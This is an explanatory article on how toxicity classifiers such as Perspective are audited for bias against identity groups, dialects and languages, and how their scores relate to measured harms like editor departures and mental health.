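A bad loss function shows up in how the model ranks comments. If comments that frighten people keep scoring in the middle of the range, below many trivial insults, no threshold will separate them from the insults, and the builders need severity data. If nearly all scores are close to zero, even for plain attacks, the model probably saw too few attacks in training. If the loss is low on the training data but high on new comments from the same source, the model has fitted peculiarities of its training set.

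Changing the threshold can't correct for raters having labelled something other than what the user wants to measure. This can happen even when the loss and the threshold are both fine, as when Perspective is used to measure incivility in congressional tweets.

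## Testing for errors that fall on particular groups

A classifier can do well on average and still fail a small group of people. Suppose 1 harmless comment in 200 mentions gay people, and a classifier flags all of these comments as toxic. Its *false positive rate*, the share of harmless comments that it flags, rises by only half a percentage point. Gay users could no longer mention being gay without being flagged, but the usual test results would look almost the same. To find such failures, testers have to choose the groups and calculate the error rates for each.

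### How a word becomes a sign of toxicity

Early classifiers trained on Wikipedia's talk pages gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) traced the problem to the training data, a set of 127,820 comments that raters had labelled toxic or not. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

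About 9.6% of the comments in their test set were toxic. If the training data had the same share, the chance that a comment containing "gay" was toxic is

0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

A model whose only input is whether a comment contains the word "gay" reaches the lowest cross-entropy by scoring comments with the word 0.58 and all others 0.09. Its average loss on comments with the word is then 0.68, compared with 1.39 if it gave them the overall rate of 0.096. Training therefore pushes the model to treat the word itself as evidence of toxicity. A better model would learn from the surrounding words whether somebody is using "gay" as an insult, but on these figures the data contained fewer than 300 harmless comments with the word.

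This can happen even if the raters made no mistakes, because people on talk pages often used the word as an insult and seldom had reason to use it otherwise.

Dixon and colleagues therefore added harmless texts containing the affected terms until the share of toxic texts among all those with a given term matched the rest of the data. They did this separately for different text lengths because toxic comments tend to be short. By the figures above, they needed around 3,200 harmless texts for "gay" alone. Harmless talk-page comments with these words were scarce, so they took 4,620 texts from Wikipedia articles and assumed they were harmless. In a labelled sample of 1,000 of these texts, 99.5% were harmless.

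### A test made of templates

To measure the effect, Dixon and colleagues wrote sentence templates and filled them with about 50 identity terms. "I am a … person, ask me anything" is harmless whatever the term, and "I hate all …" is toxic. The templates produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. If two sentences from the same template get different scores, the difference must come from the term.

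They compared the original model with one trained on the added texts, and with a control that had 4,620 randomly chosen texts from Wikipedia articles instead. They trained each model ten times and averaged the results.

| Model | ROC AUC on ordinary comments | ROC AUC on templates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.960 | 0.952 |
| Random texts added | 0.957 | 0.946 |
| Harmless texts with identity terms added | 0.959 | 0.960 |

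Adding the chosen texts improved the results on templates with almost no loss of performance elsewhere, and the control shows that adding more text alone doesn't have this effect. The original and repaired models differ by 0.001 in the middle column, so an ordinary test wouldn't reveal the problem.

A single AUC for all the templates doesn't reveal which terms cause trouble, so Dixon and colleagues also calculated the false positive rate for each term t and added up the distances from the overall rate:

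false positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPR_t|

The sum is zero if the classifier wrongly flags harmless sentences equally often for every term. After the repair it fell from 74.13 to 52.94, and the same sum for missed toxic sentences fell from 36.73 to 30.73. The sum over fifty terms can't exceed 50 for one model, so these figures presumably cover all ten training runs. If so, a term's false positive rate differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points on average before the repair and 11 points after it, which is still a large gap.

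Whether such a gap is unfair depends on how a site uses the scores. Dixon and colleagues point out that if a site reviews comments before publishing them, starting with the highest scores, harmless comments with the word "gay" may appear sooner than other harmless comments.

### Pinned AUC and what replaced it

An error rate applies to only one threshold, but users of a service like Perspective choose different thresholds. Dixon and colleagues therefore proposed *pinned AUC*, the ROC AUC on a set of comments in which half contain a given identity term and half are drawn from the whole test set.

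In *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019), Borkan, Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw advised against using pinned AUC. When they removed half of the harmless "gay" sentences from the template test, the pinned AUC of Perspective's first version rose from 0.87 to 0.91, although the classifier had not changed.

This is because AUC compares pairs of comments, one toxic and one harmless. In the pinned mixture, each comment may come from the group or from the rest of the data, so there are four kinds of pair. Perspective did badly only on pairs in which the harmless comment contained "gay" and the toxic one didn't. These made up a quarter of all pairs in the balanced test but only about a sixth after the removal, so they lowered the AUC less. Real data are rarely balanced. In Civil Comments, for example, raters found 28% of the comments that mention homosexuality toxic, compared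 with 8% of all comments.

Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, report the comparisons separately. Their names for two of them are abbreviations: BPSN stands for "background positive, subgroup negative", where positive means toxic, and BNSP for the reverse. These are the results for "gay" on the templates:

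| Metric | Harmless sentences | Toxic sentences | Perspective, first version | Sixth version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subgroup AUC | With "gay" | With "gay" | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| BPSN AUC | With "gay" | Other sentences | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| BNSP AUC | Other sentences | With "gay" | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Among sentences with "gay", the first version separated toxic sentences from harmless ones almost perfectly. But a harmless sentence with the word scored higher than a toxic sentence without it 43% of the time, so no single threshold could work for both groups of sentences. For "homosexual", the probability that a toxic sentence without the word scored higher than a harmless sentence with it (the BPSN AUC) rose from 0.43, worse than guessing, to 0.91.

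Two further metrics, the *average equality gaps*, compare the scores of sentences that mention a group with those of the rest of the set, one for harmless sentences and the other for toxic ones. A gap is zero if neither set of sentences tends to score higher, and 0.5 if the group's sentences always score higher. For harmless sentences with "gay", the gap barely moved, from 0.48 to 0.47. Even in the sixth version, such a sentence outscored a harmless sentence from the rest of the set 97% of the time. A site that acts only on very high scores may not notice, but a researcher who averages scores would overestimate the toxicity of discussions among gay people.

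### What template tests miss

The templates are short and blunt, and they cover only terms their writers thought of. For a more realistic test, Borkan and colleagues had raters mark the groups mentioned in 450,000 real comments. Raters also catch phrases such as "same-sex marriage", which a list of identity terms would miss.

Both versions of Perspective showed more bias on the real comments than on the templates. On comments under 100 characters, the sixth version showed less bias for most groups, though not for Black and Asian people, for whom Jigsaw had added no texts. On comments of all lengths, the two versions differed much less. Jigsaw had added most of the texts to the short comments, where the imbalance was largest, and the improvement was mostly limited to the groups and lengths for which it had added them.

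The templates are also all in standard English, so they can show how a classifier treats comments *about* a group, but not how it treats comments by people who don't write in standard English.

### Errors already in the ratings

Adding harmless text to the training data helps if the ratings are right but the sample is unbalanced. If raters mistake a dialect for abuse, the classifier will learn the same mistake from more of their ratings.

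In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) investigated this for African American English, a dialect used by many but not all African Americans and by some other people. They took two collections of tweets labelled by crowd-workers, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000, and estimated from each tweet's words how likely it was to be in the dialect. This likelihood correlated with the label "offensive" in the first collection (0.42) and with "abusive" in the second (0.35).

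Classifiers trained on these tweets learned the pattern:

| Classifier's wrong label | African American English | White-aligned English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Offensive" (first collection) | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| "Abusive" (second collection) | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The first classifier was nevertheless more accurate on tweets in African American English, at 94.3% compared with 87.5%. More than three-quarters of the tweets in that collection were labelled "offensive", and the share was even higher for this dialect, so a classifier that tends to predict "offensive" usually matches the labels. Someone who compared only accuracy would conclude that the classifier favours African Americans.

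The false positive rates may even be too low, because they treat the raters' labels as the truth.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five collections of tweets and found bias against African-American English in all of them. But a correlation between dialect and labels can't show that the raters were wrong. Many of the tweets came from searches for offensive terms, so those in the dialect might have been more offensive.

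Sap and colleagues therefore had three separate groups of crowd-workers rate the same 1,351 tweets, with five ratings per tweet in each group. One group saw only the tweet, one also saw its likely dialect, and one also saw the author's likely race. Raters who saw only the tweet judged that tweets in African American English could offend somebody in 42.5% of their ratings. This fell to 33.1% when raters saw the likely dialect and 30.1% when they saw the likely race. When raters were asked whether the tweets offended them personally, only information about race made a significant difference, lowering the share from 26.9% to 18.0%.

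The tweets were identical in all three conditions, so the raters' assumptions about the author clearly affected their answers. It is less clear that the lower figures are correct. Raters also read in the instructions that certain words are usually harmless when Black people use them, so some may have followed that hint. Others may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge. About three-quarters of the raters were white. Having speakers of the dialect rate the tweets would be a better test, though speakers differ too, and ratings depend on raters' beliefs as well as their background.

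*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) warns that even with perfect labels, a model can learn and amplify a link between dialect and abuse, as models have with the word "gay". The paper proposes adversarial training, in which one part of a model learns to identify the dialect from the features another part uses to detect abuse, and training discourages features that reveal it. This can help even if some labels are biased, but it needs a reliable way to identify the dialect.

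Perspective had the problem too. It gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 0.95 and "I saw him yesterday" 0.06. But the size of the effect depends heavily on the sample. Sap and colleagues found that the dialect's correlation with Perspective's score was 0.31 and 0.45 in the two labelled collections, but only 0.06 in 100,000 random tweets.

### Reclaimed words and hatred without slurs

Some groups have reclaimed words that others use against them. Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) ran Perspective on tweets by prominent American drag queens. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reports that a significant number of these accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens often trade mock insults, which help them cope with real hostility, and the classifier couldn't distinguish the two.

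The opposite error is missing *implicit hate*, which demeans a group without slurs, swearing or open threats. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that ties a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin, using only words that are inoffensive on their own.

HateCheck includes both kinds of case, such as the harmless "We fought hard for queer rights" and the hateful "That's only natural for a queer like you". It is a set of *functional tests*, each of which checks one ability and is scored separately, so success at one can't hide failure at another. Sabadin and colleagues report that the four systems in the original study recognised only about 18% to 40% of reclaimed slurs as harmless, and the two commercial systems did worst. All four handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. Sabadin and colleagues suggest that classifiers see plenty of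 harmless swearing in training but few slurs used in solidarity, which would make this the same failure as with "gay".

Reclaimed words aren't always harmless when members of the group use them, because some people still find them painful. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, stress that attitudes to reclaimed language vary within communities and that automated moderation doesn't capture this.

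### What recent audits found

Most of these results concern systems from before 2022. In 2024, Hartmann, Oueslati and their co-authors sent over five million queries to five commercial services: Perspective and the moderation services of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. On ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly machine-written statements with a lot of implicit hate, the results for four of them were:

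| Service | Harmless texts flagged | Hateful texts missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| Perspective | 1.2% | 75.4% |

OpenAI's service flagged 5.6% of the harmless texts. Its published miss rate of 33.2% is inconsistent with its published accuracy of 70.3%. Half of the texts were hateful, so that accuracy would mean the service missed about 54% of them.

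Perspective's miss rate is partly due to its threshold. Its AUC on the same texts was 0.83, the second best of the five, so a lower threshold would catch many more hateful texts but also produce more false positives. Google's service instead produced many false positives, labeling 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people toxic when only 200 were.

Hartmann and colleagues also swapped identity terms in otherwise identical sentences. All five services gave higher scores to sentences with terms for LGBTQ people than to those with terms for the majority. The average difference for "gay" was 0.24. The bias was weak for some other groups, and most services scored terms for Latino people slightly lower than terms for white people. OpenAI's service was the least biased overall.

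The researchers then read a sample of the errors. Neutral sentences that contained an identity term made up 6% of Perspective's false positives and 15% to 27% of the other services'. These are shares of each service's false positives, so they don't measure how often it makes this mistake. All five services also flagged *counter-speech*, in which people answer hatred and often quote it.

Some builders now use language models as raters, but these models have some of the same difficulties. USC Viterbi's *Flagged for Being Queer* (2024) reports Dorn and Kezar's finding that these models routinely mislabel queer people's speech as harmful, especially when it contains reclaimed slurs.

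Sabadin and colleagues tested *guard models*, language models trained to recognise unsafe requests to a chatbot. They used HateCheck and its versions in ten other languages to compare two guard models from 2025, Qwen3Guard (in two sizes) and PolyGuard, with an ordinary toxicity classifier and a list of offensive words. The harmless test cases are designed to resemble hate speech, for example by quoting or rejecting it.

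| Language | Classifier: flagged / missed | Qwen3Guard 8B: flagged / missed | PolyGuard: flagged / missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 52% / 42% | 26% / 9% | 61% / 1% |
| German | 52% / 40% | 31% / 16% | 65% / 6% |
| Arabic | 44% / 52% | 29% / 63% | 69% / 16% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 58% / 19% | 20% / 77% | 57% / 40% |

"Flagged" is the share of harmless cases that the system treated as harmful, and "missed" is the share of implicit hate that it let through. Both guard models caught most of the implicit hate in English. PolyGuard missed the least, but it also flagged 61% of the harmless look-alikes. The guard models were better than the classifier at ranking implicit hate above the harmless cases in English. The classifier's AUC was 0.52, hardly better than guessing, compared with 0.84 for the larger Qwen3Guard and 0.87 for PolyGuard.

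The false positive rates would be much lower on ordinary comments, few of which resemble hate speech. The guard models were also used for a task they weren't designed for. All three researchers have ties to Tuteliq, a company that sells the kind of moderation the paper recommends, which judges messages by their function rather than their wording. The researchers used public test cases and released their code, so others can check the figures.

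Results for one system are also weak evidence about another. ACSH's *From Town Square to Twitter Feed* describes a comparison of seven moderation systems in which researchers found "substantial variation in their classification of identical content".

### Differences between languages

A better model can widen the gap between languages. The small version of Qwen3Guard had an AUC of 0.73 in English, 0.55 in Arabic and 0.54 in Hindi. The larger version reached 0.84 in English but only 0.59 in Arabic and 0.54 in Hindi. Individual native speakers labelled the test cases with a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless cases) of 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi, so the test cases don't explain the model's low scores in those languages.

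Perspective's errors can make text in other languages score either lower or higher than its English equivalent. In their review of the service, Hartmann and colleagues cite a test by Ghosh and colleagues in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. A site with a removal threshold of 0.8 would remove the English insult and leave up the Hindi one. Nogara and colleagues found that German tweets scored higher than their English translations. A single adjustment for every language other than English would therefore make one of these errors worse.

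False positives alone can be misleading. The word list that Sabadin and colleagues tested flagged none of the harmless Hindi cases, the best result of any language. But it also missed all of the implicit hate, because its Hindi words were in Devanagari script and the test cases were in Latin script, so none of the words could match.

### The case for the defence

Defenders of these systems can point out that the repairs improved the results Jigsaw measured. The BPSN AUC for "homosexual" more than doubled, and years later Perspective made fewer mistakes on neutral identity terms than its competitors. The original HateCheck study found no systematic bias in Perspective against particular target groups. Jigsaw also published its failure and ran a public competition on it, which Hartmann and colleagues call rare among commercial providers. They warn that Perspective's flaws are unusually well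 documented because Jigsaw disclosed so much, and that this doesn't make it worse than services nobody can inspect.

This evidence shows only that Jigsaw could repair errors that somebody had noticed and measured. The repairs didn't reliably extend to longer comments or other groups. Measuring such errors is still not routine. Vergani (2026), in *Can AI reliably detect online hate?*, summarises a review of 56 studies of hate speech detection, of which only 35.7% fully reported an analysis of bias or fairness.

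A second defence is that people make mistakes too. The native speakers who checked the French version of HateCheck labelled 55% of the harmless look-alikes hateful, and three guard models did as well or better. Automation also spares human moderators, a benefit that accuracy figures leave out. York and McSherry (2026) call this its primary benefit in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, an article for the digital-rights organisation EFF, though they criticise its uneven errors.

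Evaluators should compare a classifier's error rates with those of the moderators who would otherwise make the decisions, on the same comments. The closest comparison is Sabadin and colleagues', in which the systems matched individual native speakers in only 4 of 55 combinations of system and language. Those speakers were labelling test cases, though, and moderators with a queue to clear might do worse. Moderators' mistakes also differ from person to person, and a colleague may correct them on appeal, whereas a classifier makes the same mistake on every site that uses it.

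### An audit procedure

The following steps combine the methods above, and take the sample sizes and the test for chance from Sabadin and colleagues.

1. Use the site's actual threshold, and choose the groups to test, including people whom comments mention, people who write in a particular dialect, and speakers of each language. Ask members of these groups which harmless phrases cause trouble.
2. For each group, collect harmless and toxic comments from the site itself. Add pairs that share the same words but differ in meaning, written by native speakers, and some implicit hate. Keep all of these out of the training data.
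3. Have people who know the dialect or language label the comments, with enough context to recognise a joke between friends. Record where they disagree.
4. Label enough comments. If the error rate is 10% elsewhere, about 200 comments per group give an 80% chance of detecting a group with a rate of 20%. Detecting a rate of 15% takes about 800. These numbers apply separately to harmless and toxic comments.
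5. Calculate the false positive rate and the miss rate for each group, and the three AUCs. A low subgroup AUC means that the classifier can't tell toxic from harmless within the group. If the subgroup AUC is high but the BPSN AUC is low, it can, but it scores the group's harmless comments too high.
6. Check whether chance could explain the gap. With ten groups of 100 comments each and a true error rate of 10% in all of them, the best and worst groups will still differ by 9.2 percentage points on average. To test a gap, shuffle the results among the groups thousands of times and count how often a gap as large appears.
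7. Look for the cause. Swap identity terms to see whether a word raises the score, and have speakers of the dialect re-rate a sample of the training data. If the ratings are sound, add harmless text. If they aren't, replace them.
8. After any repair, measure both kinds of error again for every group, not only the one that prompted the repair.

The table below shows false positives for an invented site. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the sample reasonably well.

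| Harmless comments | Checked | Wrongly flagged | False positive rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mention gay people | 200 | 24 | 12% | 8% to 17% |
| Written in African American English | 200 | 30 | 15% | 11% to 21% |
| Mention Muslims | 50 | 4 | 8% | 3% to 19% |
| All others | 400 | 12 | 3% | 2% to 5% |

Suppose the first two groups each make up 2% of the site's harmless comments, the third makes up 1%, and no comment belongs to two groups. The overall false positive rate is then 3.5%, barely above the rate for the other comments. Yet the site wrongly flags comments that mention gay people at four times the rate for the other comments, and comments in African American English at five times that rate. Neither group's interval overlaps with the interval for the other comments, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences.

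The result for comments that mention Muslims is inconclusive. The true rate could be about the same as everyone else's or six times as high, so the site needs to label more of these comments before deciding anything.

Raising the threshold for comments that contain "gay" would quickly lower the 12%. But many attacks on gay people contain the same word, and the site would miss some that it now catches. To measure how many more it would miss, the site would need to label toxic comments about gay people as well.

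## Comparing scores with what happens to people

The error rates in an audit depend on labels, and the people who label comments are seldom the people the comments hurt. An audit can therefore show that a classifier treats two groups alike without showing whether high-scoring comments do more harm than low-scoring ones. Testing that requires an *outcome check*, which compares the scores with something that happens to people, such as distress, an assault or leaving a website.

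Collecting more ratings can't replace measuring what happens to people. With ten ratings, the estimated share of people who find a divisive comment toxic is typically off by about 16 percentage points, and with a thousand ratings by less than 2. But all thousand raters are still guessing how the comment affects somebody else. If strangers underestimate how much a certain kind of remark frightens its target, asking more of them makes the estimate more precise but still too low.

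### Choosing what to compare

Researchers can compare toxicity scores with whether people leave a discussion, an outcome suggested by Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. Websites already log this, but people may leave for reasons other than suffering, or stay despite it. Distress is closer to harm, but researchers have to ask people about it, and those who left for good are the hardest to reach. Violence is the most serious outcome, but it is too rare to trace to a single comment's score, so researchers compare whole towns or countries.

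The choice of comparison group matters as much as the choice of outcome. On Wikipedia, busy editors get more toxic comments because they make more edits that somebody can object to. If you simply compared editors who had received a toxic comment with those who hadn't, abuse would seem to make people edit more. Random assignment solves this problem. Since researchers can't send people abuse, they can instead hide it from a randomly chosen group.

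How long a study follows people should depend on the outcome it measures. Anger may fade within an hour, but a study of departures needs months, because an editor who stays away for a week may just be on holiday. Over a longer period, though, more unrelated events can also affect the outcome.

### What toxic comments did to Wikipedia's editors

Smirnov, Oprea and Strohmaier (2023), in *Toxic comments are associated with reduced activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia*, analysed 57 million comments on the user talk pages of 8.5 million editors, in Wikipedia's six busiest languages. Each user talk page belongs to one editor, so comments there are nearly always addressed to that person. The researchers took the comments from the pages' revision histories, which include comments later deleted, and counted a comment as toxic if it scored at least 0.8 on any of Perspective's six attributes.

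For each editor who had received a toxic comment, they counted the days with at least one edit in the 100 days before it and the 100 days after it. They needed a control group because editors are unusually active around the time of any comment, toxic or not, since comments tend to be reactions to edits. To find equally busy editors who had received only non-toxic comments, they assumed that each edit has the same small chance p of provoking a toxic comment. An editor with N edits then gets at least one with probability

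1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is one in a thousand, this is about 10% for an editor with 100 edits and 86% for one with 2,000. The researchers drew the control group with these probabilities, which gave it the same average activity beforehand as the group that had received toxic comments. They then calculated

change = (after − before, toxic comment) − (after − before, non-toxic comment)

The change was −1.2 active days on the English edition, based on 36,332 editors who had received a toxic comment. On the other editions it ranged from −0.3 days in Italian to −1.9 in French, and all six results were statistically significant. Smirnov and colleagues warn against comparing the languages, because a score of 0.8 may not mean the same thing in each.

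The loss of 1.2 days is an average over editors who carried on as before, editors who took a break and editors who never came back. To study the last group, the researchers compared edits followed by a toxic comment with other edits. They did this separately for an editor's first edit, second edit and so on up to the hundredth, because newcomers leave much more often. On the English edition, 47% of editors stop after their first edit, while 0.7% of those who reach their hundredth stop there. The risk of leaving was higher after a toxic comment in every edition and at every stage. For editors who received one after their first or second edit, the chance of continuing was 1.8 times lower.

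In these data, higher scores go with more harm. Smirnov and colleagues repeated the analysis on the English edition with thresholds from 0.2 to 0.9 and found larger losses at higher thresholds and no clear loss at the lowest ones. Editors were also more likely to leave after a comment that scored 0.9 than after one that scored 0.8.

The average loss can rise with the threshold even if every insult does equal damage, so the rise doesn't show that the score measures how badly a comment hurts. Suppose every real insult makes its target lose two active days and false positives have no effect. If half of the comments above a low threshold are real insults, the average loss is one day. If nine in ten are real insults above a high threshold, it is 1.8 days. The researchers' own simulations support this reading. When they built data with a true loss of one day per editor and moved some editors into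 the wrong group, their estimates of the loss were generally below one day.

A bigger doubt is whether editors become less active because of toxic comments or because of the disputes around them. If two editors fight over an article for weeks and one finally insults the other, the insulted editor may leave because they lost the fight, and would have left even if their opponent had stayed polite. Someone who vandalises pages may get both an insult and a block, and the block alone would stop them from editing. The control group doesn't rule out either explanation, because a typical non-toxic comment isn't part of a fight. Smirnov and colleagues acknowledge that a wider conflict could cause both the comment and the drop in activity. A stricter test would take editors whose work had been undone and compare those who got an insult with those who got a polite explanation.

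The researchers support a causal reading with the Wikimedia Foundation's 2015 harassment survey of 3,845 Wikipedians. Among those who had witnessed harassment, 20% reported that they stopped contributing for a while and 5% that they stopped altogether. These answers give people's own reasons for stopping, which editing records can't show. But participants volunteered for the survey, and people who have left Wikipedia are unlikely to answer it. Together, the survey and the editing records make it likely that abuse drives some editors away, but the figure of 1.2 days probably includes some effect of the disputes themselves.

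Smirnov and colleagues also simulated what would happen if toxic comments became far more common. If a toxic comment followed every edit, almost all of a generation of editors would eventually leave. The simulation assumes that the comments cause the whole difference in departures, so its results are open to the same doubt.

Much of Perspective's training data came from Wikipedia talk pages, so its scores may track departures less well on other sites.

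### Hiding toxic posts from readers

If toxic comments drive people out of discussions, hiding them should keep people in. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested this in the summer and autumn of 2022 in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*. The 742 participants, recruited mostly through Twitter ads aimed at American adults, installed a browser extension without being told exactly what it would do. For the first two weeks, it only recorded what they saw. For the next six weeks, for a randomly chosen half of the participants, it hid every post and comment on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube that scored above 0.3 on the classifier Detoxify.

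The extension removed 6.6% of the text the platforms tried to show these people, and the average toxicity score of what they saw fell by 73%. They then used the platforms less. An index of engagement, which combines time spent, content viewed, clicks, posts and several other measures, fell by 0.054 standard deviations. They spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook (a 9% drop) and saw 27% fewer ads there. Time on Twitter didn't change significantly. They also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, mostly social media sites where the extension hid nothing, such as Reddit.

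The drop in engagement is small, and for the overall index it is significant only at the 10% level after adjusting for similarity between the same person's days. The evidence for the Facebook result is stronger after the same adjustment. Still, there is no sign of the increase in engagement that one would expect from the "leave a discussion" part of the definition.

The participants' own posts also became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. The extension didn't alter what they wrote, so the change must come from what they read. Perhaps hostility spreads by example or, more simply, people who don't see an insult can't answer it with another. Either way, this outcome is itself a classifier's score, so it is a weaker check than minutes or departures. The averages also started low, so the 30% drop on Facebook was a fall of 0.011 from 0.037.

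### Targets and bystanders

The two studies observed people in different positions, so they may not contradict each other even though toxic comments go with less activity on Wikipedia and more on Facebook. Smirnov and colleagues studied editors who found insults addressed to them on their own talk pages. The participants in the browser extension study were bystanders, since most of what the extension hid was presumably aimed at other people.

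A single comment can reduce the time its target spends on a forum and increase the time onlookers spend there. Suppose someone insults a regular member, who stays away for a day and so spends 40 fewer minutes on the forum. Two hundred others each spend an extra minute reading the quarrel. The forum's statistics show a gain of 160 minutes, and its owners could easily conclude that the insult improved the discussion.

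The evidence supports the "leave a discussion" premise for targets, especially newcomers, but goes against it for the average bystander. Jigsaw's wording doesn't distinguish between the two groups, so the score mixes two predictions.

### Clicking and wanting to see more

Bystanders who spend longer among toxic posts may still wish they had never seen them. Economists call how well off people are, by their own judgment, their *welfare*, and often infer it from behaviour by assuming that people do more of what they like. *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski, 2024) shows how that inference can fail. If a nasty post makes further time on the platform more attractive, for example because the user wants to read the replies or answer back, it can lengthen the visit and still make the user worse off. In the model, a platform funded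 by advertising can profit from showing such posts. Because the posts lower what people will pay to belong, a platform funded by subscriptions can't, unless it also benefits from the number of its users.

In the same paper as the browser extension, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues report a survey experiment with 4,120 Americans that measured the two separately. Participants practised copying out social media posts, then named the lowest payment they would accept to copy out 100 more. One practice post had four versions. Some people read "What is so difficult to understand? I hate Mondays", and others read the same words with a racial group in place of Mondays. A third group read "You are very misguided", and a fourth read a post that used an obscenity and called them a moron. Each post had a link to its comments, which participants could choose to open.

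| | Hateful post | Profane post |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perspective score (milder version) | 0.80 (0.29) | 0.98 (0.28) |
| Change in people who opened the comments | +9.4 points | +2.8 points (not significant) |
| Change in payment demanded | +$0.62 | +$0.03 (not significant) |
| Entertainment rating out of 100 (milder version) | 24 (35) | 39 (34) |

Together, the two kinds of toxic post raised the share of people who opened the comments by 6.1 percentage points, from a base of around a third. The hateful post attracted the most clicks, but these were evidence of curiosity rather than enjoyment, since people found it less entertaining than its milder version and wanted more money to read others like it.

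The profane post scored higher (0.98) than the hateful one (0.80), even though the profane post seems to have done its readers no harm and the hateful one seems to have done them some. One post of each kind can't establish a pattern, but this result is what one would expect of a score that doesn't measure severity.

The payment result loses statistical significance if the researchers leave out the 411 participants from a pilot study or count only people who understood all the instructions. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues revised the paper in May 2026, and its abstract now covers engagement, the toxicity of users' own posts, the move to other platforms and the role of curiosity, but no longer mentions welfare. The engagement results therefore remain main findings, while the claim that hateful posts lower welfare is best treated as a plausible suggestion. The experiment does not, however,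 support the opposite assumption that people who click more are happier.

### Anxiety and depression

The browser experiment ended with questions about well-being and found no significant effect, but only about half of the participants answered them. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports a new experiment designed to measure this outcome, funded by Jigsaw and the Civic Health Project. A similar extension hid posts and comments that scored above 0.33 on Perspective, this time on Facebook, X and Reddit. Participants filled in two questionnaires that doctors use to screen for anxiety and depression, before the experiment and again after six weeks. The analysis covers 664 Americans in two waves, one during the 2024 election campaign and one in the summer of 2025.

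Combined symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations among people with filtered feeds, relative to everyone else, with a 95% interval from about 0.05 to 0.25. Anxiety rose by 0.7 points on a scale that goes up to 21, and depression by 1.0 point on a scale that goes up to 27. The filter also raised the share of people with at least moderate symptoms of either condition, which had been 31% at the start, by 12 percentage points.

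The experiment included a control that the earlier one lacked. For some participants, the extension hid about as many posts but chose them at random, and their symptoms were no worse than those of people who saw everything. So seeing fewer posts doesn't explain the result. More than half of the 1,394 people who enrolled dropped out of the analysis, but at similar rates whether or not the extension filtered their feeds.

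The researchers attribute the harm that filtering did to mental health to hostile posts being part of social life. Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations among people with filtered feeds, though this figure comes from only 342 questionnaires in the second wave. The harm to mental health was greater for people whose feeds drew more on personal accounts and less on celebrities and organisations. It was close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where discussions are organised around topics more than acquaintances.

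Two other explanations fit the same facts. First, the filter hid posts only from the participant. Friends could still see a quarrel, join in and refer to it later, which could make the participant feel left out. This wouldn't happen if a platform removed the post for everybody. Second, a low threshold also hides friendly swearing and mock insults, which probably come mostly from personal accounts. Hiding random posts doesn't test for this, because few of them are friends' rude jokes. The researchers could separate the effect of losing hostile posts from that of losing misclassified friendly ones by having people read a sample of the hidden posts from each participant's friends.

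The participants were again bystanders. The result is good evidence that hiding content Perspective scores above 0.33 doesn't relieve the average reader's distress. It provides little evidence about people who receive threats in their messages, partly because the extension didn't filter direct messages.

In this experiment, a classifier measured what people saw and the participants reported only how they felt, so a gloomy participant couldn't exaggerate both. In the 2015 survey of Wikipedians, the same people reported both the harassment and its effects. Someone who feels bad may remember more harassment, and the two answers would then be correlated even if neither caused the other.

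### Political hostility

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) found that seeing fewer hostile posts made people feel better, at least briefly. They studied 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X during the summer of the 2024 campaign. After three days of observation, a browser extension changed the participants' feeds for a week. It moved hostile political posts far down the feed in one experiment and added more of them in another.

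A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties, and the extension acted on posts with at least four. The researchers didn't select posts by toxicity, so a calm argument for ignoring an election result could qualify. An obscene rant about a football referee could not, because it isn't political.

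| | Fewer such posts | More such posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment (0 to 100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger, while reading the feed (0 to 100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, while reading the feed (0 to 100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The researchers measured anger and sadness through short questions in the feed itself. When they asked afterwards about emotions over the past week, they found no significant effect. The emotional effect appears to be real but brief. This may be why the experiment on mental health, which measured anger only in a later survey, found no change either.

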